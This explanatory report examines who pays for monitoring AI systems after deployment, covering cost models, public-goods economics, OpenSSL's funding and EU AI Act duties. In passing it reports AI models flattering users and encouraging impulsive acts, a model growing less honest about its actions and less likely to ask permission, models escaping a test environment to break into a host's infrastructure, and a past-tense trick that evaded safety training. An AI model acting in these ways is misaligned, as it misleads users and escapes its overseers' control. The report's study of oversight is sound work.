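# Who pays for safety monitoring after an AI system is widely deployed

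## What monitoring involves and who pays for it today

Post-deployment monitoring means watching an AI system in real use, collecting and investigating reports of harm, and passing on the findings. It starts when a developer, the company that trains an AI model, releases the model, and it continues for as long as people use it. Much of that use is through deployers, which are organisations that put someone else's model into their own product or work. Examples include a bank that runs its customer chat on a rented model and a hospital that uses one to summarise notes. Every step of monitoring costs money, and it is not obvious who should pay, because much of the benefit goes to people who have paid nothing towards it.

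### Why testing before release is not enough

Before release, developers already test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and ask people to try to provoke bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, gives three reasons why this testing falls short. Many benchmarks measure the wrong thing, for instance because a model can answer a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Good scores are also a poor guide to how models perform in real use. In one experiment, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Finally, nobody can predict everything that people will try. In some tests, putting a harmful request into the past tense got round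 a model's safety training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that the company's release checks missed. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant. The update had scored well, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use, the company could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive acts.

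Testing does stop some models. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release because it had got worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. But testers can find that a model has got worse only if they already have a measure of the trait and an earlier result to compare. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process included no measure of sycophancy.

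### One incident, stage by stage

An invented case shows what monitoring involves. A small firm sells a phone app for people who take several medicines, and the app's assistant runs on a model rented from a developer. The developer updates the model, and the new version passes its tests but is a little more likely to agree with users. The old version told users who said they felt fine and wanted to stop their blood thinner to call their doctor, but the new one often encourages them to stop. One user, a retired man, stops taking his tablets and has a stroke.

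Monitoring starts with logging and automated detection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies that run models typically use layers of classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. A fast classifier screens messages and replies as they pass, a slower one re-examines whatever the fast one flagged, and a periodic review of stored logs may turn up patterns that both missed. None of this helps the retired man, because the classifiers screen for content such as weapons and abuse, not friendly sentences about tablets.

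Automated monitors often miss problems in generative AI services. For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers or engineers, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The false alarm rate was also higher, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Most of these incidents were slow or failed service rather than harm to anyone, but users were often the ones who spotted bad answers. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

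The case therefore depends on passive reporting, which means waiting for someone to report harm. The man's daughter finds the conversation on his phone and writes to the app firm. Its support desk takes three weeks to recognize that the model may be at fault, and then looks for somewhere to send her message. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of eleven developers and found an explicit reporting channel in six of them, though practice inside the companies may be better than the documents suggest. The law in some places requires companies to report the most serious incidents, but people like the daughter may still not know whom to contact.

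Cataloguing makes scattered reports searchable. A registry is a shared catalogue of flaws or incidents with common identifiers and descriptions, and AI has two well-known partial versions. The AI Incident Database is a community-driven collection maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Both mainly group news articles about the same event, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. This tilts them towards novel, emotive or deadly cases, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that an entry can take days, weeks or months to appear. The daughter could submit a report to the AI Incident Database herself, if she knew it existed. Otherwise, neither catalogue will include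 the stroke until a newspaper reports it, and until then the maker of a diabetes app built on the same model can't find it there.

Investigation is harder, because the evidence sits in different hands. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide it into three kinds:

- Model integration and usage information: which products and industries a model has gone into. The host, meaning the company whose servers run the model, usually has this.
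- Application usage information: what people do with a particular product and how it responds. The maker of the application usually has this.
- Incident and impact information: harm, near misses and wider effects on society. This comes mostly from observation, for example through incident reports, surveys of affected people or employment figures.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses the same division, and adds that better analysis of impacts and incidents will need sustained funding. In the invented case, the host knows that forty other apps run the same version of the model. The app firm has only the last thirty days of conversations, because it deletes older logs to save on storage and protect privacy. A hospital has the record of the stroke. An investigator would want all of this, along with the developer's notes on what changed in the update, before deciding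 whether the model did harm or the man would have stopped taking his tablets anyway.

Few people outside the companies can monitor this closely. Stein and Dunlop (2024) observed in *Safe beyond sale* that hosts are reluctant to disclose who uses their models because of competition and privacy. Public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when a developer keeps its incident records to itself, outsiders cannot analyse the failure or hold the developer to account.

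Warning and repair come last. Repair can be quick once someone knows what is wrong. OpenAI changed the standing instructions to its sycophantic model late on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Engineers short of time often choose rollbacks. At Microsoft, faulty code caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Warning other people is a separate job and easy to skip. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring mostly stay in internal documents, while lawsuits, regulators' orders and public statements reach the news. So in the invented case, the developer restores the old version within two days of understanding the problem, but nobody writes to the forty other firms or to the users who stopped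 their tablets in the months before.

### What practitioners say gets in the way

The fullest survey of the obstacles is by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 under the number NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with 157 people from across the AI supply chain. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring, each with a question attached:

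- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operations: does it give consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: are its outputs good, and is it transparent to the people using it?
- security: is it safe from attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it keep to the relevant laws, standards and directives?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

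The medicine app's problem falls largely under human factors. This category made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it.

Several of the barriers are financial. Participants spoke of the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", in computing and staff, and thought these costs were especially high for AI agents that work through long tasks. Qualified people are hard to hire, and an organisation without them may not know what to watch. The correct answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or missing. Slow effects show up only if someone keeps tracking for a long time. To keep an agent's reasoning readable to a monitor, a developer may also have to accept a slightly weaker model or one that is more expensive to run. Some researchers call this less visible tradeoff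 a "monitorability tax".

Other barriers concern willingness to pay. One participant said that customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they already want it. Others described pressure to ship quickly, paperwork that delays field studies for months, and few rewards for reporting incidents. The question "Who should do monitoring?" remained open. All this is testimony, taken from careful notes rather than recordings. It is good evidence of what practitioners complain about, but it includes no sums of money, so it is weak evidence of how much each problem costs.

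### Costs that rise with use and costs that do not

Checking each conversation costs a small amount because content filters need their own computing power. A registry or an investigation team costs about the same whether people hold ten million conversations in a year or ten billion. If *F* is the fixed cost for the year, *c* the cost of checking one conversation and *n* the number of conversations that year, the total cost is *F + cn* and the average per conversation is *c + F/n*.

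To see why the difference matters, suppose checking a conversation costs a hundredth of a cent and an investigation team costs $2 million a year. At ten million conversations a year, the checks cost $1,000 in total, while the team costs 20 cents per conversation. At ten billion, the checks cost $1 million and the team costs a fiftieth of a cent per conversation. A small deployer can afford the checks but could not justify having its own team. Many deployers could share one team cheaply if they can agree how to split the cost.

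Human review falls somewhere in between. If a classifier wrongly flags one conversation in ten thousand, ten billion conversations produce a million false alarms, and the company must either pay people to sort them or loosen the filter and miss more real problems. Searching stored logs for an unsuspected fault costs less because reviewers need only a sample. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a reviewer needs about 300,000 conversations picked at random, however many there are in total, though the reviewer may still fail to recognise the example. Only blocking bad replies as they happen requires checking every conversation.

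### Who pays now

The table shows roughly who usually pays for each stage today, though company practice varies a good deal.

| Stage | Developers | Deployers | Donors and volunteers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and automated detection | Classifiers and log review for models they host | Logs and monitoring tools for their own products | Little, for want of access | Mainly for AI that agencies use themselves |
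| Reporting | Reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws | Complaint desks, forwarding of reports | Time spent writing and submitting reports | Offices that receive legally required reports |
| Cataloguing | Internal records | Internal records | AI Incident Database and similar collections | OECD monitor, through an intergovernmental body |
| Investigation | Internal response teams; about half of eleven developers describe one | Their own part of the system | Academics and civil society, working mostly from public evidence | Some research grants; regulators' inquiries |
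| Warning and repair | Rollback, retraining, notices to customers | Changes to their product, notices to users | Publicity | Regulators' orders and public warnings |

Companies spend the most on monitoring that protects their own products and less on monitoring that would mostly benefit others. Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that civil society was driving AI monitoring, with limited capacity. They listed who pays among the main challenges for governments, and warned that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless someone designs the incentives carefully.

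More money for monitoring could come from four main sources. A levy is a compulsory contribution that an authority divides among companies by a formula, with no particular service to the payer in return. A regulatory fee is what a regulated company pays for a regulator's review or supervision. A customer charge is what the people or organisations that use AI pay for monitoring. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants from general taxation, usually for one year.

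US law calls a regulatory fee a "user fee", which can be misleading because the user is the regulated company, which uses the regulator's services. For example, a drug maker pays a user fee when it asks the Food and Drug Administration to review a new medicine. Patients who later take the medicine pay toward the fee only to the extent that the company recovers it through its prices.

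## Why companies acting alone fund too little monitoring

A company will pay for monitoring as long as each additional dollar spent returns at least a dollar, whether by keeping customers or avoiding lawsuits. Much monitoring meets that condition and needs no outside funding. Companies underfund monitoring that mostly benefits rivals, rivals' customers or people who have never used the product.

### Which stages are public goods

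One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude people who have not paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, distinguishes public goods from three other kinds. A private good, such as oil, has neither of these properties. A club good, such as an academic journal, can serve another reader without leaving less for the rest, but its owner can exclude people who have not paid. A common good, such as fish in the ocean, is open to everyone but can be used up.

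Their paper treats AI safety as a whole. The stages of monitoring differ a good deal when tested one at a time:

| Part of monitoring | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and automated detection | Yes, each check uses computing power | Yes | Private |
| Repair of a developer's own model | Mostly, since the work rarely fixes another model | Yes | Private |
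| Reports and catalogue entries | No | Yes, by charging for access | Club, or public if open |
| Investigators' time | Yes | Yes for a company's team, no for an office that takes every case | Private or common |
| Findings of an investigation | No | Only until someone publishes them | Club, then public |
| Warnings | No | Not if they are to reach everyone at risk | Public |

In the medicine-app case, the developer restored the old model to fix its own product. Its customers would have noticed if it had not, and they could have left. A levy that funded such repairs would mostly pay companies for work they already do. Some of this work also benefits outsiders, because a filter that stops a model from drafting a scam protects people who are not customers of any AI company.

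Companies could fund a catalogue of faults as a club, open only to firms that pay. If the forty firms that build on the same model shared an investigation team and its records at a total cost of $2 million a year, each would pay $50,000. Clubs work best when they have few members and those members know that they benefit. But a fee that keeps out a forty-first firm would save almost no money and would leave that firm's users exposed. The AI Incident Database is free to read, and so is CVE, the catalogue of software flaws whose US government funding nearly lapsed in 2025.

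Investigators' time, by contrast, is limited. Someone working on the stroke case cannot work on the next one, so an office that accepts every complaint for free will soon have a backlog.

Warnings are the clearest example of a public good. A warning sent only to subscribers would miss the people who stopped taking their tablets last month, since none of them would have thought to subscribe. A warning sent to everyone also helps competitors, who can check their own models for the same problem for free, while the headlines name the company that disclosed it. The one exception to the case for openness is information that could help people misuse a model. Blomquist and colleagues describe a tension between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. For example, a detailed account of how users got past a filter would also show others how to do it, so it may be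 better to share it only within a closed club.

### How large the shortfall can be

The rule for how much of a public good to supply comes from a 1954 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, which Blomquist and colleagues list among the key works on the subject. With bread, each buyer compares the price of a loaf with what it is worth to him. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit at once, so the benefits add up. Supply is efficient when the last dollar spent is worth exactly a dollar to everyone put together. If *B*ᵢ(*M*) is what person *i* gains from total spending *M*, and *B*ᵢ′(*M*) is the extra gain from one more dollar, the condition is

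*B*₁′(*M*) + *B*₂′(*M*) + … + *B*ₙ′(*M*) = 1.

An invented example shows how far companies can underfund monitoring. Five developers together spend *M* million dollars a year on monitoring that benefits them all. Each values it at 20 ln *M* (in $ million), and the public values it at 200 ln *M*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so a developer gains about $14 million when total spending rises from $10 million to $20 million, and the same amount when it rises from $100 million to $200 million. One more dollar of monitoring is worth 20/*M* dollars to each developer and 200/*M* dollars to the public.

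A developer that considers only its own benefit will add money until 20/*M* = 1, which gives *M* = 20. This is the total from all five developers, however they split it, because none of them has a reason to add more once total spending reaches $20 million. If the five agree on a joint budget that counts the benefits to all of them, 100/*M* = 1 and *M* = 100. Including the public's benefits gives 300/*M* = 1 and *M* = 300.

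| Situation | Condition | *M* ($ million) | Net benefit to everyone, compared with developers acting alone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone, with 50 cents of liability or bad publicity per dollar | 20/*M* = 1.50 | 13.3 | −115 |
| Acting alone | 20/*M* = 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Developers agree among themselves | 100/*M* = 1 | 100 | +403 |
| Efficient level | 300/*M* = 1 | 300 | +532 |
| Twice the efficient level | none | 600 | +440 |

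Getting the developers to cooperate achieves about three quarters of the possible gain without public money. But the agreement is fragile, because if four developers pay $20 million each, the fifth can pay nothing, save its $20 million and lose monitoring worth only about $4.5 million to it. Even if the five trusted each other completely, they would not raise total spending from $100 million to $300 million, because each would have to pay another $40 million for benefits worth about $22 million. The public would gain about $220 million from that increase, so it could pay the whole extra $200 million and still be better off.

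Developers do have other reasons to monitor. A good record attracts large customers, and catching a fault early can prevent a lawsuit. If these rewards return 50 cents of every dollar spent on monitoring, the developer spends until 20/*M* = 0.50, and the total doubles to $40 million. To reach $300 million this way, the rewards would have to cover about 93 cents of every dollar. They may come close to that for leaks of a business customer's data, where the customer notices and has a contract to enforce. They seem less likely to do so for slow harms to people who cannot tell which model was involved.

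Liability can also discourage monitoring, because looking for faults creates a record of what the company knew, and publishing them invites claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers publish tests of what their models can do because it helps sales, whereas reporting risks could bring lawsuits. If each dollar of monitoring also brings the company paying for it 50 cents of expected liability or bad publicity, that dollar costs the company $1.50, and total spending falls to about $13 million. The efficient level is still $300 million, because much of that 50 cents would be compensation, which moves money from the company to the people it harmed and uses up nothing. Whether liability increases or reduces monitoring overall depends on the liability rule.

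Spending on monitoring can also be too high. Raising it from $300 million to $600 million leaves everyone together $92 million worse off, because the extra monitoring finds too little to justify the expense. Monitoring can also reduce users' privacy, which is a real loss rather than a transfer, even though it appears in no budget. If every dollar of monitoring takes away 50 cents' worth of privacy, the efficient level drops to $200 million. The weakest number in the example is the value of monitoring to the public, 200 ln *M*, because nobody has measured that value. If the public valued monitoring only as much as a single developer does, the efficient level would be $120 million, and an agreement among the developers would fund most of that amount. The case for outside money therefore depends on how much harm monitoring prevents to people outside the companies.

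Company size also matters. Blomquist and colleagues mention the "privileged group", actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. They are referring to powerful states, but a dominant developer could do the same. If one of the five companies had most of the users and valued monitoring at 60 ln *M*, it would fund $60 million of monitoring by itself, and the other four would pay nothing.

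### When one company's effort can replace another's

The example adds up everyone's spending, which assumes that a dollar from one company does as much good as a dollar from another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that this is only one of several cases. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied Hirshleifer's cases to computer systems that depend on several people's work. He illustrates them with a city wall, whose strength may depend on the combined work of all the builders (total effort) or on its lowest point (weakest link). If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter (best shot).

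The chance of finding a rare fault in logs depends on the firms' total effort. The forty firms in the invented case could split a sample of 300,000 conversations by reading 7,500 each, assuming the fault is equally common in all their apps, or one firm could read them all. In Varian's model, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, the others free ride, and the total is always too low. The wrong participant may also end up doing the work. A hospital app with a lot to lose might pay people to read logs that the developer could have searched for a tenth of the price. The total is never higher when companies decide in turn than when they all decide at once, because a company that moves early may commit to doing little and leave the job to someone else. Pooled money suits this kind of work, provided that it goes to whoever can do it most cheaply.

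Keeping fraudsters off AI models is closer to a weakest-link problem. A gang that wants help writing scam messages can try five models and use the one whose developer fails to notice. Extra spending by the other four developers does little, because the gang can still use the fifth model. Varian finds that the least motivated participant determines how reliable the whole system is. He also finds that where costs differ, adding participants makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is likely to have a weaker weakest member.

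Free riding is less of a worry when protection depends on the company that monitors least, because effort above that minimum is wasted and effort below it reduces protection for everyone. If the companies are identical, the best outcome they can settle on is also the efficient one for them, though not for the victims of the fraud, whose losses the model leaves out. But they can also settle on no monitoring if none of them expects the others to monitor. A minimum standard that every company expects the others to meet would therefore do more good than a larger fund. Protection against some kinds of misuse would still be weak whatever the other companies do, because anyone can download some models and run them privately, where the developer keeps no logs.

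Explaining a flaw that many models share is a best-shot task. If one team worked out why the past-tense trick gets around safety training, for example, it could save every other developer the work. Five teams on the same problem would mostly repeat one another, although a second is useful for catching the first one's mistakes. In Varian's model, a single participant does this work too, and again does too little because it ignores the benefit to everyone else. A single investigator funded by all the developers would suit this case well. Varian adds that many real systems mix the three cases, as monitoring does.

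### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

The best-documented example of this kind of underfunding is OpenSSL, a free library of code that encrypts traffic between computers. By 2014, banks, phone makers and armed forces depended on it. On 7 April that year, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords.

Steve Marquess, president of the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances shortly afterwards in an essay that Zeus News carries in full. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. Total revenue had never passed $1 million in a year, and most of it came from contract work at $250 an hour. The project had one full-time developer, and Marquess thought it needed at least six full-time people. Customers paid for features they wanted or for work towards a US government security certificate, and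 with very few exceptions their contracts did not cover code review, security or other basic upkeep. The Department of Defense had paid substantial sums over a decade for the certificates, which in his view did nothing for the overall quality of the code. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, calculated that $2,000 a year buys about 20 hours of a good programmer's attention for more than half a million lines of code.

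Some of the richest companies in the world were free riding on the library. More money might not have prevented Heartbleed, though. Marquess pointed out that an experienced programmer had written the faulty code and that the team had reviewed it without spotting the problem. Anyone could read the code, and many companies and government agencies had the money to check it. Even so, two years passed before Google found the flaw, followed soon afterwards by the security firm Codenomicon.

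Funding came after the damage. Around 200 people sent a total of about $9,000 within a week, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. SDxCentral (2014) reported that Nokia Solutions and Networks had made the largest single contribution in the project's history, spread over two years. In late April the Linux Foundation, a non-profit consortium that supports open-source software, launched a joint fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative to find and support neglected projects. By 29 May, the fund had 17 corporate backers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business (Linux Foundation, 2014).

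Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported the size of the fund a day later. In 2015, commitments were roughly $5.5 million over three years (eWeek, 2015), so the total had barely grown after the scare passed. Divided equally among the 17 backers, that is about $110,000 a year each, and OpenSSL was only one of the projects the fund had to cover.

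The fund paid for two full-time people on OpenSSL for three years and for a security audit (OpenSSL, 2023). The project expected this to be a stopgap. Sponsorship varied too much from year to year to support hiring, so from 2020 the project's main income came from support contracts. Companies bought technical help, fixes for old versions, or a security certificate under their own brand. By August 2023, just over 70 contracts were paying for eight full-time people. OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the commercial side of the project, reported 21 staff for 2025 and no income from donations or sponsorship. A separate non-profit arm, the OpenSSL Foundation, still depends partly on sponsors, and a grant-maker called Alpha-Omega funded another security audit (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024).

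The lasting solution was therefore to sell a private good alongside the public one. A company with a support contract gets prompt help, and everyone else gets the resulting fixes for free. Marquess had already identified support contracts in 2014 as the paid work with the widest benefit, because the team would usually have wanted to fix the problems anyway. An AI registry could try giving away its entries and charging for technical help. But paying customers influence what gets done, and the people most at risk may not be customers.

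OpenSSL is a single case, and it is famous because it went wrong. Also, nobody charged for the library itself, whereas AI developers sell access to their models and so have good reason to look after them. The comparison holds best for parts of AI monitoring that belong to nobody, such as catalogues of faults, investigations that span several companies, and warnings.

### What AI developers disclose after release

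AI developers rarely publish what they spend on monitoring, so there are no comparable accounts for them. Their disclosures are a rough substitute, because sharing information is the part of monitoring that benefits a company least. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on whether they disclose each of 100 items. Seven of the items concern post-deployment monitoring, including rewards for finding flaws, legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith, and reporting of misuse. The average score on these seven was 43%, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. The average was 29% for impact, which covers who uses a model and in what products, and 25% for usage data. No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its main model.

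The same developers averaged 69% on their acceptable use policies and 75% on safeguards for the businesses that build on their models. Disclosure is highest where a customer wants the information or a regulator expects it, as the theory would predict. The index is imperfect evidence about funding, because a company that monitors carefully but doesn't disclose it gets no credit. The fall in the average total score, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, is also hard to interpret, since 55 of the 100 items were new. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary by Stanford CRFM, the university centre that helps run the index, contains a clearer sign of declining interest. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report on their own practices, and in 2025 only 30% did.

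The scores support the argument that large customers reward monitoring, though with only 13 companies the evidence is suggestive at best. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 79% on the monitoring items, and the other nine averaged 27%. Part of the gap may reflect effort on the paperwork, since all four wrote their own reports and most of the nine did not. But the three among the nine that did, Google, Meta and OpenAI, still averaged only 48%. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds on a model also takes on its risks, and so asks more questions than a consumer would. This theory doesn't explain why IBM scored 100% on monitoring. Wan and colleagues also think that incentives explain only some of the differences, and that much depends on what each company chooses to do.

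Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found a similar pattern in more than 150 documents concerning 13 organisations that provide AI models. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and what it may do to jobs, but still cannot tell how common harms and serious incidents are. Incident reporting had made moderate progress among the leading organisations and limited progress elsewhere. Some providers voluntarily shared security incidents, but they often overlooked broader harms to users and society. Self-interest would produce roughly this pattern, because a company that shares news of an attack can hope that other companies will warn it in return, while harmed users have nothing similar to offer.

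## Requiring developers to monitor their own systems

The simplest way to fund monitoring is to require companies by law to monitor their own systems and report serious harm. Each company pays out of its own budget, as it does for fire exits, so no government has to raise a tax or run a fund. A legal minimum would also deal with the developer that pays nothing and relies on the other four. The drawback is that each company has to look for evidence against itself.

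### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places two such duties on the "providers" of "high-risk" AI systems, in Articles 72 and 73. The high-risk category covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. It also covers some AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The provider is usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. For the medicine app, that would be the small app firm rather than the developer of the model it rents.

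A compliance guide from Standard Intelligence summarises the monitoring duty in Article 72 as collecting, documenting and analysing data on the system throughout its lifetime. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The European Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for these plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, dropped the mandatory template to give companies more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Organisations that use a high-risk system have a smaller role. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on data protection, explains that they must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and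 tell the provider about serious incidents.

Article 73 is about reporting. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, gives providers three deadlines for telling the national authority:

- 15 days for most serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or, as the law firm Latham & Watkins puts it in plainer terms, disruption of critical infrastructure

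These deadlines are maximums, and in most cases the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to act on the report.

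Article 73 would probably not require anyone to report the retired man's stroke. If the app counts as a medical device, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and separate device rules cover the stroke. If it is an ordinary information app, it may not be high-risk, in which case Article 73 would not apply.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and many follow an official code of practice to meet them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power for the people who manage risk. This is close to a spending rule, but it sets no amount. Reporting under these duties has begun. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging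 Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law required a report in this case but may not in future cases.

### When the duties start

The EU postponed most of its high-risk rules less than a week before they were due to apply. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Technical standards and national authorities were both late. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the change, notes that several countries had not appointed an authority and that the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports.

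It is less clear whether the postponement covers Articles 72 and 73. It formally applies to three sections of Chapter III, but the two articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats both as applying since 2 August 2026 to some Annex I products, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reports. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

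The later dates make more sense, though a court could disagree. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are postponed, and until they apply it is unclear whom the duties would bind. The amended Act also exempts systems that reach the market before the Chapter III rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

That exemption may matter more than the delay. If a company sells one unit before the deadline, later units of that model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A company that launches in November 2027 could sell an unchanged product for years without meeting either duty, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI products change often, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on which updates count as significant.

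### What in-house monitoring costs

The Act does not set a budget for monitoring, and companies publish few figures on what they spend. Some of the most useful figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers, and found that they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a later design that saves computing by screening in two stages. It added about 1% and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

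Developers can use filters to catch known problems, but to find unknown ones they need some way of seeing what people use the system for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described an early tool for this in *Clio*. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups, so that staff can see patterns without reading the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

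Suppose the medicine app handles a million conversations a year, running the model costs two cents per conversation, and a person checks 0.05% of conversations at $5 each. The two cents and the $5 are invented, and the other figures come from Anthropic.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 1,000,000 × $0.02 | $20,000 |
| Filters, 2025 design | 23.7% of $20,000 | $4,740 |
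| Filters, 2026 design | 1% of $20,000 | $200 |
| Usage analysis of every conversation | 10 × $49 | $490 |
| People checking flagged conversations | 500 × $5 | $2,500 |

With the newer filters, monitoring costs about $3,200 a year, or a third of a cent per conversation. Human labor accounts for more than three quarters of that. A proper investigation that took three weeks of a specialist's time at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, nearly four times the annual total for routine checks.

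The example probably understates the cost of a good system. Anthropic built its filters mainly to block help with weapons, but a filter for bad advice about tablets would need a pharmacist to define bad advice and check examples. Even so, computing costs are unlikely to be the main reason a company monitors too little.

### The record of required drug studies

Drug makers have had this kind of duty for longer. Trials before approval are usually too small and short to show harms that are rare or slow to appear, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug on condition that its maker runs and pays for further studies. Since 2007, the FDA has been able to require such studies for safety reasons and to fine companies that fail to carry them out.

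*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed up 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had finished 54% of them and had not started 20%. Another 25% were under way or late. Companies can have legitimate reasons for not starting a study. The FDA sometimes agrees to a late start, and recruiting patients is hard when they can get the drug without joining a trial. But in the meantime, doctors were prescribing the drugs without the information the studies were supposed to provide.

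Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious illness onto the market on early evidence if its maker later confirms that it works. The inspector general of the US health department reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. These trials test benefit more than safety, but the incentive is similar, since a company already selling the drug has little to gain from a bad result. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

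Monitoring is easier for AI companies in one respect, because they already hold records of how people use their systems and don't have to recruit participants. But their duty is vaguer. The FDA usually specifies the question a study must answer and its due date, so outsiders can count the late studies. Under Article 72, the provider writes its own plan, so a company could follow a weak plan perfectly and outsiders couldn't detect the problem by counting missed deadlines.

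### Deciding how hard to look

Suppose the medicine app gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. A sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including an example, and a sample of 300,000 has a 95% chance. At Clio's price, analysing the small sample costs $5 and the large one about $150, so the saving is too small to justify choosing the small one.

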